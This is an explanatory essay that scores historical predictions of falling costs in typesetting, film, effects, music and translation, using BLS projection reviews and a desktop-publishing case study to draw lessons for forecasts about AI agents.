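# Predictions of falling costs in creative production: how accurate they were, and what they say about forecasts for AI agents

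## What the predictions claimed, and how cost, price, output and jobs are linked

A cost-collapse prediction is a claim, made on a known date, that a technology will cut the cost of producing something by a large fraction, often half or more, within a stated or implied time. Since the 1950s, engineers, film directors, journalists and market researchers have made many such predictions about creative work. They expected computers to transform typesetting, filming, special effects, music and translation, usually with large savings. People now make similar forecasts about AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Unlike these forecasts, the older predictions can already be compared with what happened.

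That comparison is hard because forecasters seldom specify whether they mean task cost, which is the cost of one step such as typesetting a page, or product cost, which is the cost of the whole magazine. Software can nearly eliminate the cost of typesetting while barely changing the cost of the magazine.

### Five technologies and what people expected of them

Desktop publishing arrived in 1985, when buyers could first combine Apple's Macintosh computer with the page-layout program PageMaker and a laser printer running Adobe's PostScript language. IEEE's *Desktop publishing* describes how one person could then do work that had needed separate specialists in typesetting, layout and paste-up (fixing strips of type to a board, ready for printing). In September 1986, The Christian Science Monitor's *For $10,000, you can put a type shop on your desk top* called the savings in money and time "extraordinary".

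Digital video spread through film-making from the 1990s. It replaced film stock, laboratory developing and, in time, the physical cutting of film. George Lucas, the creator of *Star Wars*, said at an April 1993 press conference that he expected digital methods to cut production costs by as much as 90%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Force Is Still With Him*.

Computer-generated imagery (CGI) replaced miniature models, painted backdrops and mechanical creatures. *AI and the creative industries* (Davies, Siddique and colleagues, 2025), a Netflix-funded study, dates the shift to the early 1990s, with *Terminator 2* and *Jurassic Park*. Lucas's forecast covered effects as well as filming. The people who built effects by hand expected something different. Phil Tippett, hired to animate the dinosaurs in *Jurassic Park* by hand, said "I've just become extinct" when he saw the first computer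 tests.

Stock music consists of ready-made recordings that a film-maker or advertiser licenses instead of commissioning a composer and hiring players. Libraries of such recordings are older than television, and online catalogues made them quick to license in the 2000s. Some of the clearest early expectations in music came from unions and were about a related technology, the synthesiser. Davies and colleagues recount that the American Federation of Musicians negotiated a contract in 1969 that banned synthesisers from commercials, and that a London branch of the British Musicians' Union voted for an outright ban in 1982. Those are forecasts about jobs, so they don't show what people expected a licensed track to cost.

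Machine translation replaces the drafting of a translation, though a person may still correct the draft, which translators call post-editing. It was first demonstrated publicly in January 1954, when an IBM computer translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English using a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules. Leon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist who had devised the approach, gave a forecast in IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954). He said that in "five, perhaps three years" electronic translation might well be an accomplished fact in important areas of several languages.

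### Four claims that often travel together

A forecast of collapsing costs can include up to four claims: the task will get cheaper, the product will get cheaper, producers will make more of it, and fewer people will work on it. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

Claims about task cost are the easiest to make and the easiest to inflate, because much depends on what the forecaster counts. Butler Cox's *Desktop Publishing* (1987), a consultancy report for business managers, put the cost of a presentation slide made on a personal computer at as little as a dollar, against $30 to $50 by traditional methods. The dollar covered film and developing, but not the $5,000 adaptor that made the slides or the hour that a manager might now spend doing a designer's job. Daniel Melcher, chairman of the publishing company R.R. Bowker, described a similar omission in 1969, in a passage reprinted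 in Improbable Research's *Computer Usefulness, 1969 and Now* (2012). Systems analysts had found a way to cut typesetting costs by 80%, but the figure left out the work of authors, who would have to do the compositor's job. The saving also depended on getting authors not to make corrections on the proofs.

A claim about product cost covers everything that goes into the finished product. Lucas seems to have meant product cost in 1993, because he supported the 90% figure with a whole product, his television series *The Young Indiana Jones Chronicles*, which he said cost a tenth as much as comparable shows.

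A prediction about output need not mention price. In a documentary about *Apocalypse Now*, its director, Francis Ford Coppola, imagined a girl in Ohio making a beautiful film with her father's camcorder (transcribed in Brain Pickings' *Francis Ford Coppola Predicts YouTube in 1991*, 2011). Desktop publishing inspired the same hope on a smaller scale. The Christian Science Monitor pointed to new magazines for balloonists and for buyers of used instruments that typesetting costs would have ruled out a few years earlier.

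Coppola also said that the "professionalism" of film-making would be destroyed, which is a claim about jobs, or close to one. It does not follow from his prediction about the girl in Ohio, because amateurs could make many films without putting any camera operators out of work, as long as audiences kept paying for professional films. Tippett's remark and the union bans were also claims about jobs, and nobody attached a number or a date to any of these claims.

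Some well-known forecasts fit under none of these headings. Dostert predicted what a machine would be able to do, but said nothing about the price of a translation or the number of translators. The market researchers at CAP International, whose study was cited in the same 1986 newspaper report, expected electronic publishing to be a $4 billion industry by 1990. That is a forecast of what publishers would spend on equipment, and they could spend a great deal without saving anything. Other statements are too vague to classify. The market researcher David Goodstein said in that report that "the whole economics of publishing will change", which may well be right, but no price series could refute it.

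### From the cost of a task to the cost of a product

The link between task cost and product cost is a multiplication. Let *s* be the cost share, the fraction of the product cost that the affected step makes up, and let *r* be the fraction by which the cost of that step falls. Then:

fall in product cost = *s* × *r*

If typesetting is 10% of the cost of producing a magazine and becomes 80% cheaper, the magazine becomes 8% cheaper to produce. Even free typesetting would cut the magazine's cost by only 10%, because the saving can't exceed typesetting's share of the cost.

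Lucas later provided a real example when he shot *Star Wars: Episode II* on digital cameras. Studio Briefing's *Lucas Says Digital Movies Will Arrive Faster Than Believed* (2000) gives his figures as about $15,000 for videotape, against some $2.5 million for film stock and processing. The cost of that step fell by more than 99%, but the step would have been only about 2% of the film's $115 million budget, so the overall saving was also about 2%. Digital shooting presumably saved money on the set and in editing too. In a later interview with the American Society of Cinematographers, Lucas spoke of "millions and millions of dollars", though even $10 million would have been less than a tenth of the budget.

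A fall in one cost reduces the total much more when that cost is a large share of it. Butler Cox printed the accounts of an IBM subsidiary in Chicago that moved the typesetting of its manuals from an outside contractor to its own system between 1983 and 1985. The system ran on a mainframe, so it was similar to desktop publishing but not an example of it. External costs had been $840,000 out of $1,160,000, or 72%, and they fell by 60%. The formula gives a 43% fall in the total, but the actual fall was 34%, because the firm's internal spending rose from $320,000 to $420,000 once it did the work itself. The formula holds only if the other costs stay the same, and in practice some of them tend to rise.

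It can also show when a predicted cut is too large. Since *r* cannot exceed one, a 90% cut in product cost is possible only if the affected steps make up at least 90% of that cost. Lucas was talking mainly about work done after shooting, but a television series' budget also covers actors, crews and locations. Either digital methods were also greatly reducing those costs, or the 90% referred to a narrower part of the budget. The newspaper's account does not make clear which.

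Economists use the same multiplication for whole economies. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates the gain in total productivity from AI by multiplying the fraction of tasks AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. The formula gives a pessimistic estimate only if its inputs are pessimistic, and people who expect agents to take over most of the steps in a job are in effect arguing for a large *s*.

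### From price to output and jobs

To get from a cheaper product to more output, one needs to know how buyers respond. The price elasticity of demand, written *e* here, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If *e* stays constant, and if sellers pass their savings on in full, then:

new output ÷ old output = (new price ÷ old price)^(−*e*)

Employment is then output multiplied by the labour that each unit needs.

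Suppose that labour is half the cost of a product, and that a new tool cuts the labour in each unit by 80%. The product's cost falls by 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, and its price falls in proportion, to 0.6 of its old level. Each unit now needs a fifth of the labour it used to, so producers must sell five times as many units to keep everyone employed. That requires a price elasticity of demand, *e*, for which 0.6^(−*e*) = 5, so *e* = ln 5 ÷ ln(1/0.6), or about 3.15. Each 1% cut in price would have to raise sales by more than 3%, throughout the whole fall in price.

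The outcome is sensitive to the elasticity, as the same example shows at other values:

| Elasticity | Output (old level = 1) | Employment (old level = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 26 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 33 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 56 |
| 3.15 | 5.0 | 100 |
| 4 | 7.7 | 154 |

*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) derives a lower threshold, with better technology adding jobs in an industry whenever the elasticity of demand is above one. The two results differ only because Bessen's model treats labour as the sole cost. A tool that halves the labour in a yard of cloth then also halves its price, and jobs hold steady if demand grows in proportion to the price cut. Where labour's share of the cost, *s*, is half, the price falls by much less than the labour does. For small improvements the threshold is then 1 ÷ *s*, or 2, and it rises as the improvement gets larger.

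People who do the affected step are more likely to lose their jobs when that step is a small share of the total cost. In the magazine example, if nearly all of the cost of typesetting is typesetters' pay, demand would need an elasticity of about 19 to keep all the typesetters employed, because the magazine gets only 8% cheaper. No product has a realistic elasticity that high. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by 13% and more than three quarters of the typesetting jobs disappear, while writers, editors and printers have 13% more work. A forecast that "publishing jobs" will fall could therefore be right about typesetters even if it is wrong about the industry as a whole.

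The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says that productivity gains from AI raise employment or wages only if demand for the output grows at an equal or greater scale. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers compete with humans for posts. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, by 0.7 at 4, and by an amount too small to distinguish from zero at 8. AI ends up doing about a third of the work in all of these runs, so the same degree of automation can come with heavy job losses or almost none. A simulation can check reasoning, but it isn't evidence about real firms. At the lowest elasticity, about 60% of the job losses came from firms hiring fewer people and 40% from layoffs. If real firms behaved the same way, data on layoffs alone would miss most of the losses.

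The output formula rests on several assumptions, and creative work strains all of them:

- The elasticity is constant. In Bessen's model it shrinks as prices fall, because new buyers flood in while most people are still priced out, and few are left once most needs are met. (Bessen finds this pattern in the history of textiles, steel and cars.)
- Nothing else moves: incomes, wages, the cost of the remaining steps, and the price of whatever buyers might choose instead.
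- There is a price to respond to. Much of what companies publish, such as manuals and internal reports, never goes on sale. The elasticity then describes how many more pages a department asks for when a page gets cheaper, which hardly anyone measures.
- The product stays the same.
- Sellers pass on their savings in full, so that price falls by the same percentage as cost. Competition pushes them that way, since a rival can undercut anyone who holds out.

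Sellers with little competition can keep the savings instead. In the worked example, the price would then stay the same even though the prediction about cost was right. Customers would have no reason to buy more, and employment would fall by the full 80%. If sellers passed on half the savings, the price would fall by 20%, and the elasticity needed to keep employment level would rise from 3.15 to about 7.2. The job losses from a technology therefore depend partly on how much competition the sellers using it face.

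### Spending the savings on a better product

The assumption that the product stays the same often fails because of quality escalation, which means spending the savings from cheaper tools on a more ambitious product instead of a cheaper one.

A hypothetical small studio makes a commercial for $200,000, half of which pays for ten effects shots at $10,000 each. New software cuts the cost of a shot to $2,000, so the studio could now make the same commercial for $120,000. But the client has seen a rival's commercial and asks for fifty shots. Those cost $100,000, which brings the bill back to $200,000. The price of the commercial hasn't changed, even though each shot costs 80% less, as the software's makers had promised. The studio makes no more commercials than before, but its effects artists are just as busy because each commercial has five times as many shots.

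Whether a prediction was accurate in such a case depends on which price it was about. A prediction that commercials would get cheaper failed completely. But the price of a given effect did fall, as other predictions said it would, and the client got something that $200,000 could not have bought before.

Computer animators have long called a similar effect Blinn's Law. *The Workflow Scale*, an essay on animation production, defines it as the tendency of waiting times to stay constant as computers improve, because artists give them more complicated scenes. It argues that artists use up modest speed-ups in this way, and that only an improvement large enough to change how an artist works with the computer has much chance of bringing a jump in efficiency, which comes with a jump in image quality.

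At his 1993 press conference, Lucas promised both a 90% saving and creative freedom. He said writers had been limiting themselves to what they thought was possible, and soon would not need to. These promises already conflicted, because a producer can keep each dollar saved by digital tools or spend it on a bigger film, but not both.

Butler Cox, a consultancy, found that organisations took up desktop publishing mainly to make documents look better, and less to save money. It gave the example of a company that sends its brochures out for typesetting but types its own sales proposals. Desktop publishing saves the company the typesetter's bill for the brochures. The company never paid a typesetter for the proposals, so using the system for them makes them look better but adds the expense of the equipment.

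## How to choose and score an old prediction

The same saving can make a prediction right about task cost and wrong about product cost, so anyone who scores old predictions needs to settle the rules before looking at the results. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) offers a good model. It has published numerical projections for individual occupations since 1966, usually every two years, and has checked many of them afterward. Alpert and Auyer (2003) scored the 1988–2000 set in *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections*. Those projections were about jobs, but most of the method works as well for prices and output.

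### Collecting the predictions

Predictions should come from sources of the time, such as newspapers, trade magazines and consultancy reports. Later lists of famous mistakes can't be used to measure accuracy because they include only predictions that were wrong. Collections of visionary remarks favor predictions that came true. Coppola's comment about the girl in Ohio is easy to find because Brain Pickings reprinted it as a prediction of YouTube, but forecasts from the same years that didn't come true are much harder to find.

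A safer method is to choose a publication and a range of years, then take every prediction in it that fits the definition, including the dull ones. BLS had an easier job because *Projections of occupational employment, 1988-2000* (Silvestri and Lukasiewicz, 1989) had given the figures for all the larger occupations together, so nobody could later pick out only the successes or only the failures.

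Even when a scorer starts with a complete list of predictions, some may be dropped before scoring. BLS had made projections for nearly 500 occupations, but the review scored only 338. It excluded catch-all categories such as "all other managers", occupations whose definitions had changed, and those with 25,000 workers or fewer. These omissions probably made the BLS projections look more accurate than they were. Among the scored occupations, the average error was 32.7% for those with 25,000 to 50,000 workers and 14.8% for those with more than 600,000, so the errors for the smallest occupations would probably have been even larger. Occupations that technology is transforming are also the most likely to be redefined, and therefore excluded. A scorer should therefore report how many predictions were dropped and why.

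### Recording who was speaking

The scorer should record what each forecaster stood to gain from the prediction. Vendors benefit when buyers expect large savings. Dostert's forecast of machine translation within five years, for example, appeared in an IBM press release about an IBM computer. Trade analysts sell reports to firms deciding whether to invest, and a forecast of upheaval makes a report more attractive. Unions have a reason to predict heavy job losses, because such predictions strengthen their case for protection. These incentives don't make a forecast wrong, and the scorer shouldn't mark it down because of them. Recording them makes it possible to check later whether some groups, such as vendors, erred more than others.

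Official forecasters can be biased even though they have nothing to sell. Alpert and Auyer concluded, as every earlier BLS evaluation had, that the BLS projections were too conservative. BLS expected 39 of the 338 occupations to grow by more than 30%, and 107 did. One cause was an internal guideline on how an occupation's share of an industry's workforce might change. Its top category, "significant", began at a change of only 20%, which encouraged analysts to project small changes. In the early 1990s, BLS added a "very large" category for changes of 50% or more. BLS still generally adjusts its projections for new technology only where it sees convincing evidence.

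### Fixing the claim before looking up the result

The scorer then writes down the exact wording, the date, the measure and the deadline, along with any conditions the speaker attached. Two entries might look like this:

| | George Lucas | BLS |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Digital methods will cut production costs by as much as 90% | Travel agents will increase from 142,000 to 219,000 |
| Date | April 1993 | November 1989 |
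| Interest | Producer already using the methods he was praising | Official forecaster |
| Measure | Product cost, judging by his comparison with other television series | Jobs, including self-employed workers |
| Deadline | None given, so ten years by rule: 2003 | 2000 |

Doing this first matters because most old predictions have more than one reasonable reading. A scorer who already knows that film budgets stayed high can read Lucas's prediction as being about film stock and mark it correct, or as being about whole films and mark it wrong. The phrase "as much as" literally allows any saving from nothing to 90%, so the scorer also has to decide whether to treat 90% as the forecast or as the top of a range, and then treat every other "up to" in the collection the same way.

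Predictions made without a deadline should all be given the same one. Ten years is a reasonable choice because BLS has used that horizon for its own projections since the late 1990s. A stated deadline may also be approximate. Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, explains that BLS long chose target years ending in 0 or 5 because a year such as 1974 would have implied too much precision. Its first detailed projections, for 1975, were meant for "a year in the mid-1970s" in which its economic assumptions held. It makes sense to score such a forecast at the stated year and then check whether moving the date by a year or two would change the verdict.

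### Vague claims and claims without probabilities

BLS could score predictions made in words because it tied each phrase to a range of numbers. Its careers guide, the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, placed occupations in six categories of predicted growth. "Much faster than average", for instance, meant growth of 31% or more, and "decline" meant a fall of 4% or more. According to BLS's *Assessing the 1988-2000 employment growth projections* (2003), 87 of the 338 occupations ended up in the predicted category and another 100 were one category away. Twelve were five categories away, which means BLS had predicted rapid growth for an occupation that shrank, or the reverse.

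BLS's 87 exact matches are fewer than a forecaster would have got by predicting "much faster than average" for every occupation. That forecast would have been right for the 106 occupations that grew by 31% or more. BLS did better when near misses are included, coming within one category for 187 occupations, compared with 140 for the uniform forecast.

Most speakers never defined their terms, so the scorer has to supply the numbers. Ideally, a second person does the same independently. "Far cheaper", for example, might mean a fall of at least half. If the two people can't agree on a range, the claim is too vague to score. David Goodstein's remark that the whole economics of publishing would change is one such claim. These claims should still be counted, because if two thirds of a field's forecasts can't be scored, its record is thinner than the few scored ones suggest.

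Missing probabilities are harder to fix. A forecast with a stated probability can be given a Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Dostert said only that electronic translation "might well" be an accomplished fact within five years. If the event fails to happen, a scorer who reads "might well" as 60% gives him 0.36, while one who reads it as 80% gives him 0.64, a much worse score for the same words. It is better to mark a hedged claim as right or wrong, record the hedge beside it, and work out how often claims of that kind came true. That frequency is weak evidence of how confident any one speaker was, but readers can use it as a starting probability for a new forecast from a similar speaker.

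### Measurements that can reverse a verdict

Whether a price prediction came true can depend on which price is used. A list price is what a seller advertises, while a quality-adjusted price index estimates what the same quality would have cost at each date. Statisticians build such an index by comparing identical models over time, or by estimating how much buyers pay for each feature. Suppose an effects workstation costs $20,000 in both 1995 and 2000, and the later machine renders four times as many frames an hour. The list price hasn't changed, but the price of rendering a frame has fallen by 75%. A prediction that rendering would cost half as much fails if scored by list price and passes if scored by the adjusted index. But the adjusted index is the wrong measure for a prediction that studios would spend half as much on computers, because it can fall by 75% while their spending stays the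 same.

For output, the choice is usually between counting works and adding up revenue. If a music library sells ten times as many licences after cutting its price by 95%, its revenue halves. Someone who predicted a boom in licensed music was right about the number of licences and wrong about the money. With a constant price elasticity of demand, *e*, the relation is:

new revenue ÷ old revenue = (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − *e*)

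When *e* is between zero and one, a price cut raises the number of works sold but lowers revenue, so whether the market grew depends on which measure is used. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 40% price cut raises the number sold by 29% and lowers revenue by 23%.

Job counts depend on who qualifies as a worker. BLS's survey of employers leaves out the self-employed, which matters a great deal in creative work. If a studio dismisses 30 of its 100 animators and hires them back as freelancers, the survey shows a 30% fall in employment. A prediction of heavy job losses would then look correct, even though the same people are doing the same work. Some surveys also count jobs while others count people, so a person with two jobs can appear twice. Rosenthal puts the gap between the job count and the people count at roughly 10% in 1978, around the time that BLS switched its projections from people to jobs.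 Comparing a figure from before the switch with one from after it could therefore show about 10% growth even if nobody had been hired.

Statistical agencies also redraw occupational codes, sometimes during the period a forecast covers. BLS projected that farming, forestry and fishing jobs would fall by 4.8% between 1988 and 2000, but the official count rose by 14.1%. It was the only one of nine broad groups for which BLS got the direction wrong. Alpert and Auyer attribute the growth to revised definitions, including a wider one for landscaping labourers, so the forecast may have been right about the work itself. For electrical engineers, BLS projected 40% growth but the count fell by 16%, partly because the 1988 count included computer engineers, who had their own category from 1989.

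When a category has been split, the usual fix is to add the new categories back together until they match the old one, and to drop the case if they can't be matched. A complete overhaul of the occupational codes in 2000 left BLS with no count for that year under the old codes. It estimated one by applying each industry's 1998 mix of occupations to the industry's total employment in 2000. The "actual" figures in the review are therefore partly estimates, and they miss any change in the mix between 1998 and 2000.

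Sampling error can also make a close result hard to score. In Rosenthal's example, BLS projects 11,000 workers and a survey estimates 10,000, an error of 10%. If the survey has a standard error of 10%, the true number could easily be anywhere from 9,000 to 11,000, so the forecast could be anywhere from 22% too high to exactly right.

### Four ways to score

The crudest way to score a prediction is to check whether the price, output or number of jobs moved in the direction the forecaster said it would. This works even for claims without numbers, but it also gives high scores to obvious predictions. A forecaster who says each year that computers will get cheaper will nearly always be right.

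Absolute percent error measures the size of the miss:

absolute percent error = |predicted − actual| ÷ actual

BLS uses this as its main score, but it gives a much larger error for missing a collapse in cost than for predicting one that doesn't happen. Suppose a task costs $100. One forecaster expects the cost to fall to $10, but it falls only to $80, an error of 87.5%. Another expects it to fall to $80, but it falls to $10, an error of 700%. Both forecasts were off by a factor of eight, but the second has an error score eight times as high.

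The ratio of predicted to actual avoids this problem. It is 0.125 for the first forecaster and 8 for the second, so both are wrong by a factor of eight. The ratio also shows the direction of the error, since a value below 1 means the prediction was too low and a value above 1 means it was too high. A scorer should average ratios with the geometric mean, which for 0.5 and 2 is 1.

Both measures depend on whether the scorer compares costs or savings. Suppose a forecaster predicts a 90% saving on a $100 job, and the real saving is 80%. The predicted saving was only 12.5% too high, but the predicted cost was 50% too low, at $10 instead of $20. Comparing the remaining cost is usually better, because that is what the buyer pays.

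The last score is the number of years by which a prediction was early or late. Calculating it requires a threshold set in advance and a series of figures that runs past the deadline. The score distinguishes forecasters who were wrong about where a technology was heading from those who were wrong only about the speed. If the threshold hasn't been reached, the entry should say so and give the latest year, as in "not reached by 2026". Leaving such cases out would make the forecasters' timing look more accurate than it was.

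### What BLS found when it scored itself

Across the 338 occupations, the mean absolute percent error was 23.2%. BLS got the direction right for roughly 70% of them, also counting a forecast as right if both the projected and the actual change were within 3% of zero. Predicting growth for every occupation would have done almost as well, at 69%, because 232 of the 338 grew.

The declines are where BLS had a chance to show skill, and it did poorly. Of the 106 occupations that shrank, it had projected a decline for only 32. It also projected declines for 30 occupations that grew, so a BLS forecast of decline was right only about half the time. (The same caution applies to more recent scores. BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* gives 86% for direction from 2014 to 2024, apparently for 22 broad groups, of which 18 grew.)

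Many of the mistakes were about automation, which BLS generally overestimated in factories and warehouses and underestimated in offices, where managers began doing their own typing and filing. BLS expected machines to replace many hand packers and projected a 12% fall in their numbers, but their numbers rose by 60%. It projected a 6% fall for typists and word processors, and their numbers fell by 51%.

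Stekler and Thomas (2005), in *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000*, rescored the same projections and compared them with a naive forecast, which the BLS review had not done. The naive forecast assumed that growth from 1976 to 1988 would repeat. For nine broad occupational groups, the BLS projections had a mean error of 5.9%, against 13.8% for the naive forecast. BLS had less of an advantage for industries. When Stekler and Thomas ranked 174 industries by growth, the BLS and naive rankings each had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual ranking (1 would be a perfect match). For the 338 occupations, the BLS correlation was only 0.43, and Stekler and Thomas could not make a naive forecast because definitions had changed.

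Stekler and Thomas also report a mean error of 45.2% for the 338 occupations, nearly double the BLS figure. The BLS figure is almost certainly correct. Only 22 occupations had errors of 60% or more, and those errors would have had to average over 400% to produce a mean of 45.2%, but the largest error, for typesetting machine operators, was 239%. When Stekler and Thomas weight each occupation by its size, however, they get a mean error of 15.0%, which fits the BLS data and reflects the smaller errors in large occupations.

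The most useful part of the review traces where the errors came from. BLS builds its projection for an occupation by taking each industry's expected employment, multiplying it by the share of that industry's workers who will be in the occupation, and adding up the results:

jobs in an occupation = sum over industries of (industry employment × occupation's share of that industry)

A projection can therefore go wrong because an industry grows or shrinks unexpectedly, or because its firms change the mix of workers they employ, which BLS calls the staffing pattern. To separate these causes, Alpert and Auyer ran the calculation twice more, once with actual industry sizes and projected staffing patterns, and once with projected industry sizes and actual staffing patterns.

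If BLS had known future industry sizes exactly, its mean error would have fallen only from 23.2% to 22.6%, whereas knowing staffing exactly would have reduced it to 9.3%. The two remaining errors don't add up to the original one, because an overestimate of an industry's size can cancel an underestimate of its staffing. Errors about industry size mattered more for some occupations. BLS was wrong about aerospace engineers mainly because it expected aerospace manufacturing to grow slightly, but the industry shrank by 3.9% a year.

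This matters for predictions about creative technologies because a new tool usually changes staffing first. A forecaster may correctly predict how many magazines or films people will want but badly misjudge how many typesetters or editors it takes to make them. Where the data allow, a scorer should check those two parts of a jobs forecast separately.

### Travel agents, scored by hand

In 1988 the United States had 142,000 travel agents. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 219,000 for 2000, which made travel agents the twelfth-fastest-growing occupation on its list. The actual number was 133,000. The table shows scores for that projection and for two invented forecasts, one that the number would not change and a pessimistic one that it would halve by 2000.

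| | BLS: 219,000 | No change: 142,000 | Halving: 71,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction (actual: down 6%) | Wrong (up 54%) | Wrong | Right |
| Absolute percent error | 86 ÷ 133 = 65% | 9 ÷ 133 = 7% | 62 ÷ 133 = 47% |
| Predicted ÷ actual | 1.65 | 1.07 | 0.53 |
| Timing | Not reached by 2025 | Not applicable | 10 to 25 years late |

The review gives the BLS error as 64.2% because it used unrounded figures. BLS missed by 86,000 jobs, more than the entire increase of 77,000 it had projected, and a forecast of no change would have been much closer.

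Nearly all of the error came from the projected staffing patterns. With the correct industry sizes, the error would still have been 66.6%, but with the correct staffing patterns it would have been 0.4%. BLS correctly expected business travel and disposable incomes to rise, but did not foresee that travellers would book their own trips on the internet.

BLS's *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*, based on a survey of employers, gives a different count of 124,030 travel agents, which excludes the self-employed. If 12% of travel agents were self-employed in 2000, as in 2025, the total would have been about 141,000. The 6% decline would then become almost no change, and the no-change forecast would be right about direction. The BLS projection would still be more than 50% too high.

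The pessimist's score depends much more on the date of scoring. In 2000 the forecast of a halving looked badly exaggerated. BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004*, based on the same survey of employers, gives 90,500 travel agents, a fall of 27% in about four years. BLS's *Travel Agents*, an entry in its careers guide, gives 82,800 for 2010, including the self-employed, and projects a 10% rise by 2020. The current entry gives 61,500 for 2025, 57% below the 1988 level, so the halving happened at some point between 2010 and 2025. A student who avoided the trade in 1988 because of the pessimist's forecast would have missed at least twelve years in which the number of jobs hardly fell.

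## Desktop publishing

The largest forecast error in the BLS review was for typesetting machine operators, whose trade was going through its second major change in twenty years. Newspapers and printing firms had switched from metal type to computers in the 1970s, and after 1985 many of their customers began setting their own type. The effect on jobs is fairly easy to measure because BLS counted the workers, but the effect on costs is much harder to measure because few organisations recorded what a page cost them before and after.

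### From the composing room to the desk

For most of the twentieth century, Linotype operators cast lines of text in metal, and compositors arranged the lines into page forms. In a 1984 article for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, the journalist Otis White described how the Miami Herald replaced this system. The newspaper unplugged its last Linotypes on July 26, 1976, and began setting everything by computer. The type came out on strips of glossy paper, which workers pasted onto boards. Compositors had served five-year apprenticeships, but the average person could learn paste-up in six months.

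Companies without a composing room bought the same service from outside. Butler Cox described the usual steps. A typesetter set the text and returned long proofs called galleys for checking, while an illustrator drew the pictures by hand. Someone then assembled the text, captions and pictures on a board, and the customer approved the result. Customers paid extra for corrections, which meant repeating some of the work. According to CreativePro's *More Print Than Not* (2006), a trade column looking back on the period, some older typographers admitted privately that authors' changes made up half of their billings.

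Four products took over most of this work. The Macintosh displayed the page on a screen, and PageMaker let the user arrange text and pictures on it instead of pasting them onto a board. PostScript described the finished page in a form that both office printers and professional typesetting machines could read. The laser printer then produced the master page that a printing firm used to make copies.

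Someone still had to write the text, and a printing firm still had to print it. Photographs needed separate treatment because a desktop laser printer managed about 300 dots per inch and a satisfactory photograph required at least 680. Butler Cox quoted a Hewlett-Packard survey in which the steps that desktop publishing eliminated had taken 65% of production time, though Hewlett-Packard sold laser printers and so had a reason to prefer a high figure. If time is a fair guide to cost, desktop publishing could save at most 65% on a master page. The saving on a printed manual would be smaller, since paper and printing still cost the same.

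### The price of a typeset page

The best before-and-after figures come from the IBM subsidiary in Chicago whose accounts Butler Cox printed. Dividing its spending by the number of master pages gives the cost of each one:

| | 1983 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Master pages | 23,000 | 24,000 |
| Outside contractors, per page | $36.50 | $14.20 |
| Internal costs, per page | $13.90 | $17.50 |
| Total per page | $50.40 | $31.70 |

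The cost of a page fell by 37%, though on a mainframe system and not a desktop one.

Other accounts describe savings but omit what the firm used to spend, so the percentage saved can't be calculated. CreativePro's columnist recalled a 1990 interview with a New York advertising agency that had saved $100,000 on typesetting in its first year. Software International, a publisher of technical manuals, had been sending out 15,000 to 20,000 pages a year. It told The Christian Science Monitor that it brought the work in-house in January 1986 and had recovered its costs by August.

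Ferranti Computer Systems, a British defence manufacturer, reported the largest gain. Its information services manager told Butler Cox that productivity had improved by 350 to 400%. Taken literally, that means each page took 78 to 80% less labour. If he meant that staff produced three and a half to four times as much as before, the reduction was 71 to 75%. Ferranti had begun its trials in 1983, before PageMaker existed, and employed 3,800 people at its Bracknell site alone, so its result is weak evidence of what an office with one Macintosh could save.

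Firms at the time mostly talked about payback, the time it would take to recover what they had spent. In a survey of large American companies by InterConsult, David Goodstein's consultancy, 89% of 247 respondents expected payback within two years. The figure in Butler Cox's European survey was 71%, but this covered only firms that had done a financial evaluation, and about half had not. Ferranti forecast payback in 25 months and achieved it in 14.

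A short payback period can go with almost any percentage saving in publishing costs. In Butler Cox's worked example, a workstation costs $8,000 to set up and $2,000 a year to run. It brings benefits of $6,000 in the first year and $7,000 in the second, so it pays for itself before the end of the second year. A benefit of $7,000 would be about a third of a $20,000 publishing budget but a third of one per cent of a $2 million budget, and the payback period would be the same in both firms. These surveys therefore support the claim that desktop publishing was a good investment, but they can't show that it made publishing much cheaper.

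### Scoring the promised savings

In 1969, Daniel Melcher discussed a prediction by unnamed systems analysts of an 80% saving on typesetting. The prediction had no deadline. The ten-year rule sets one of 1979, but there is no reliable price for a typeset page in that year to check it against. In the passage that Improbable Research reprinted, Melcher wrote that most large publishers already had computers, but very few reported net savings. Companies with $5 million in sales expected savings when they reached $10 million, and those at $10 million expected them at $20 million.

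Sixteen years after Melcher wrote, the IBM subsidiary was still paying $63 for every $100 it had once spent on a page. An 80% saving would have cut that to $20. Ferranti saved close to 80%, but only on labour. The analysts may therefore have been roughly right about the saving on the compositor's task, though they expected it many years too early, and far too optimistic about the cost of the whole page.

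Melcher had objected to having authors do the compositor's work, which later became a selling point of desktop publishing. The Christian Science Monitor opened its 1986 report with Susan Ovans of the Hull Newsweekly in Massachusetts, who could edit, typeset and lay out a page without leaving her seat. Her time still cost money, though it didn't appear on a typesetter's invoice. Butler Cox pointed to a different hidden drawback: amateurs who designed their own pages might make them worse.

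The newspaper's figure of $10,000 for a desktop type shop described prices in 1986, and it was quite accurate. A year later, Butler Cox put the cost at $4,000 to $9,000 per workstation for organisations that already owned suitable personal computers, plus $1,000 to $2,000 a year in running costs such as breakdowns and retraining, which the newspaper had left out. The newspaper's forecast of "extraordinary" savings is too vague to score, as is Goodstein's claim in the same article that desktop publishing could become the greatest single contributor to the rise of literacy.

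Numerical forecasts of equipment sales varied widely. CAP International expected desktop publishing to grow from $55 million in 1985 to nearly $1 billion in 1990, almost 80% a year. Butler Cox quoted projections of $2 billion to $4 billion for the American market in 1990. The lowest of these was about twice CAP's figure, so the forecasts can't all have been accurate unless they covered different equipment. CAP's own analyst, Julie McCann, told the newspaper that there was "a lot of hype" and advised buyers to test the software on their own work first.

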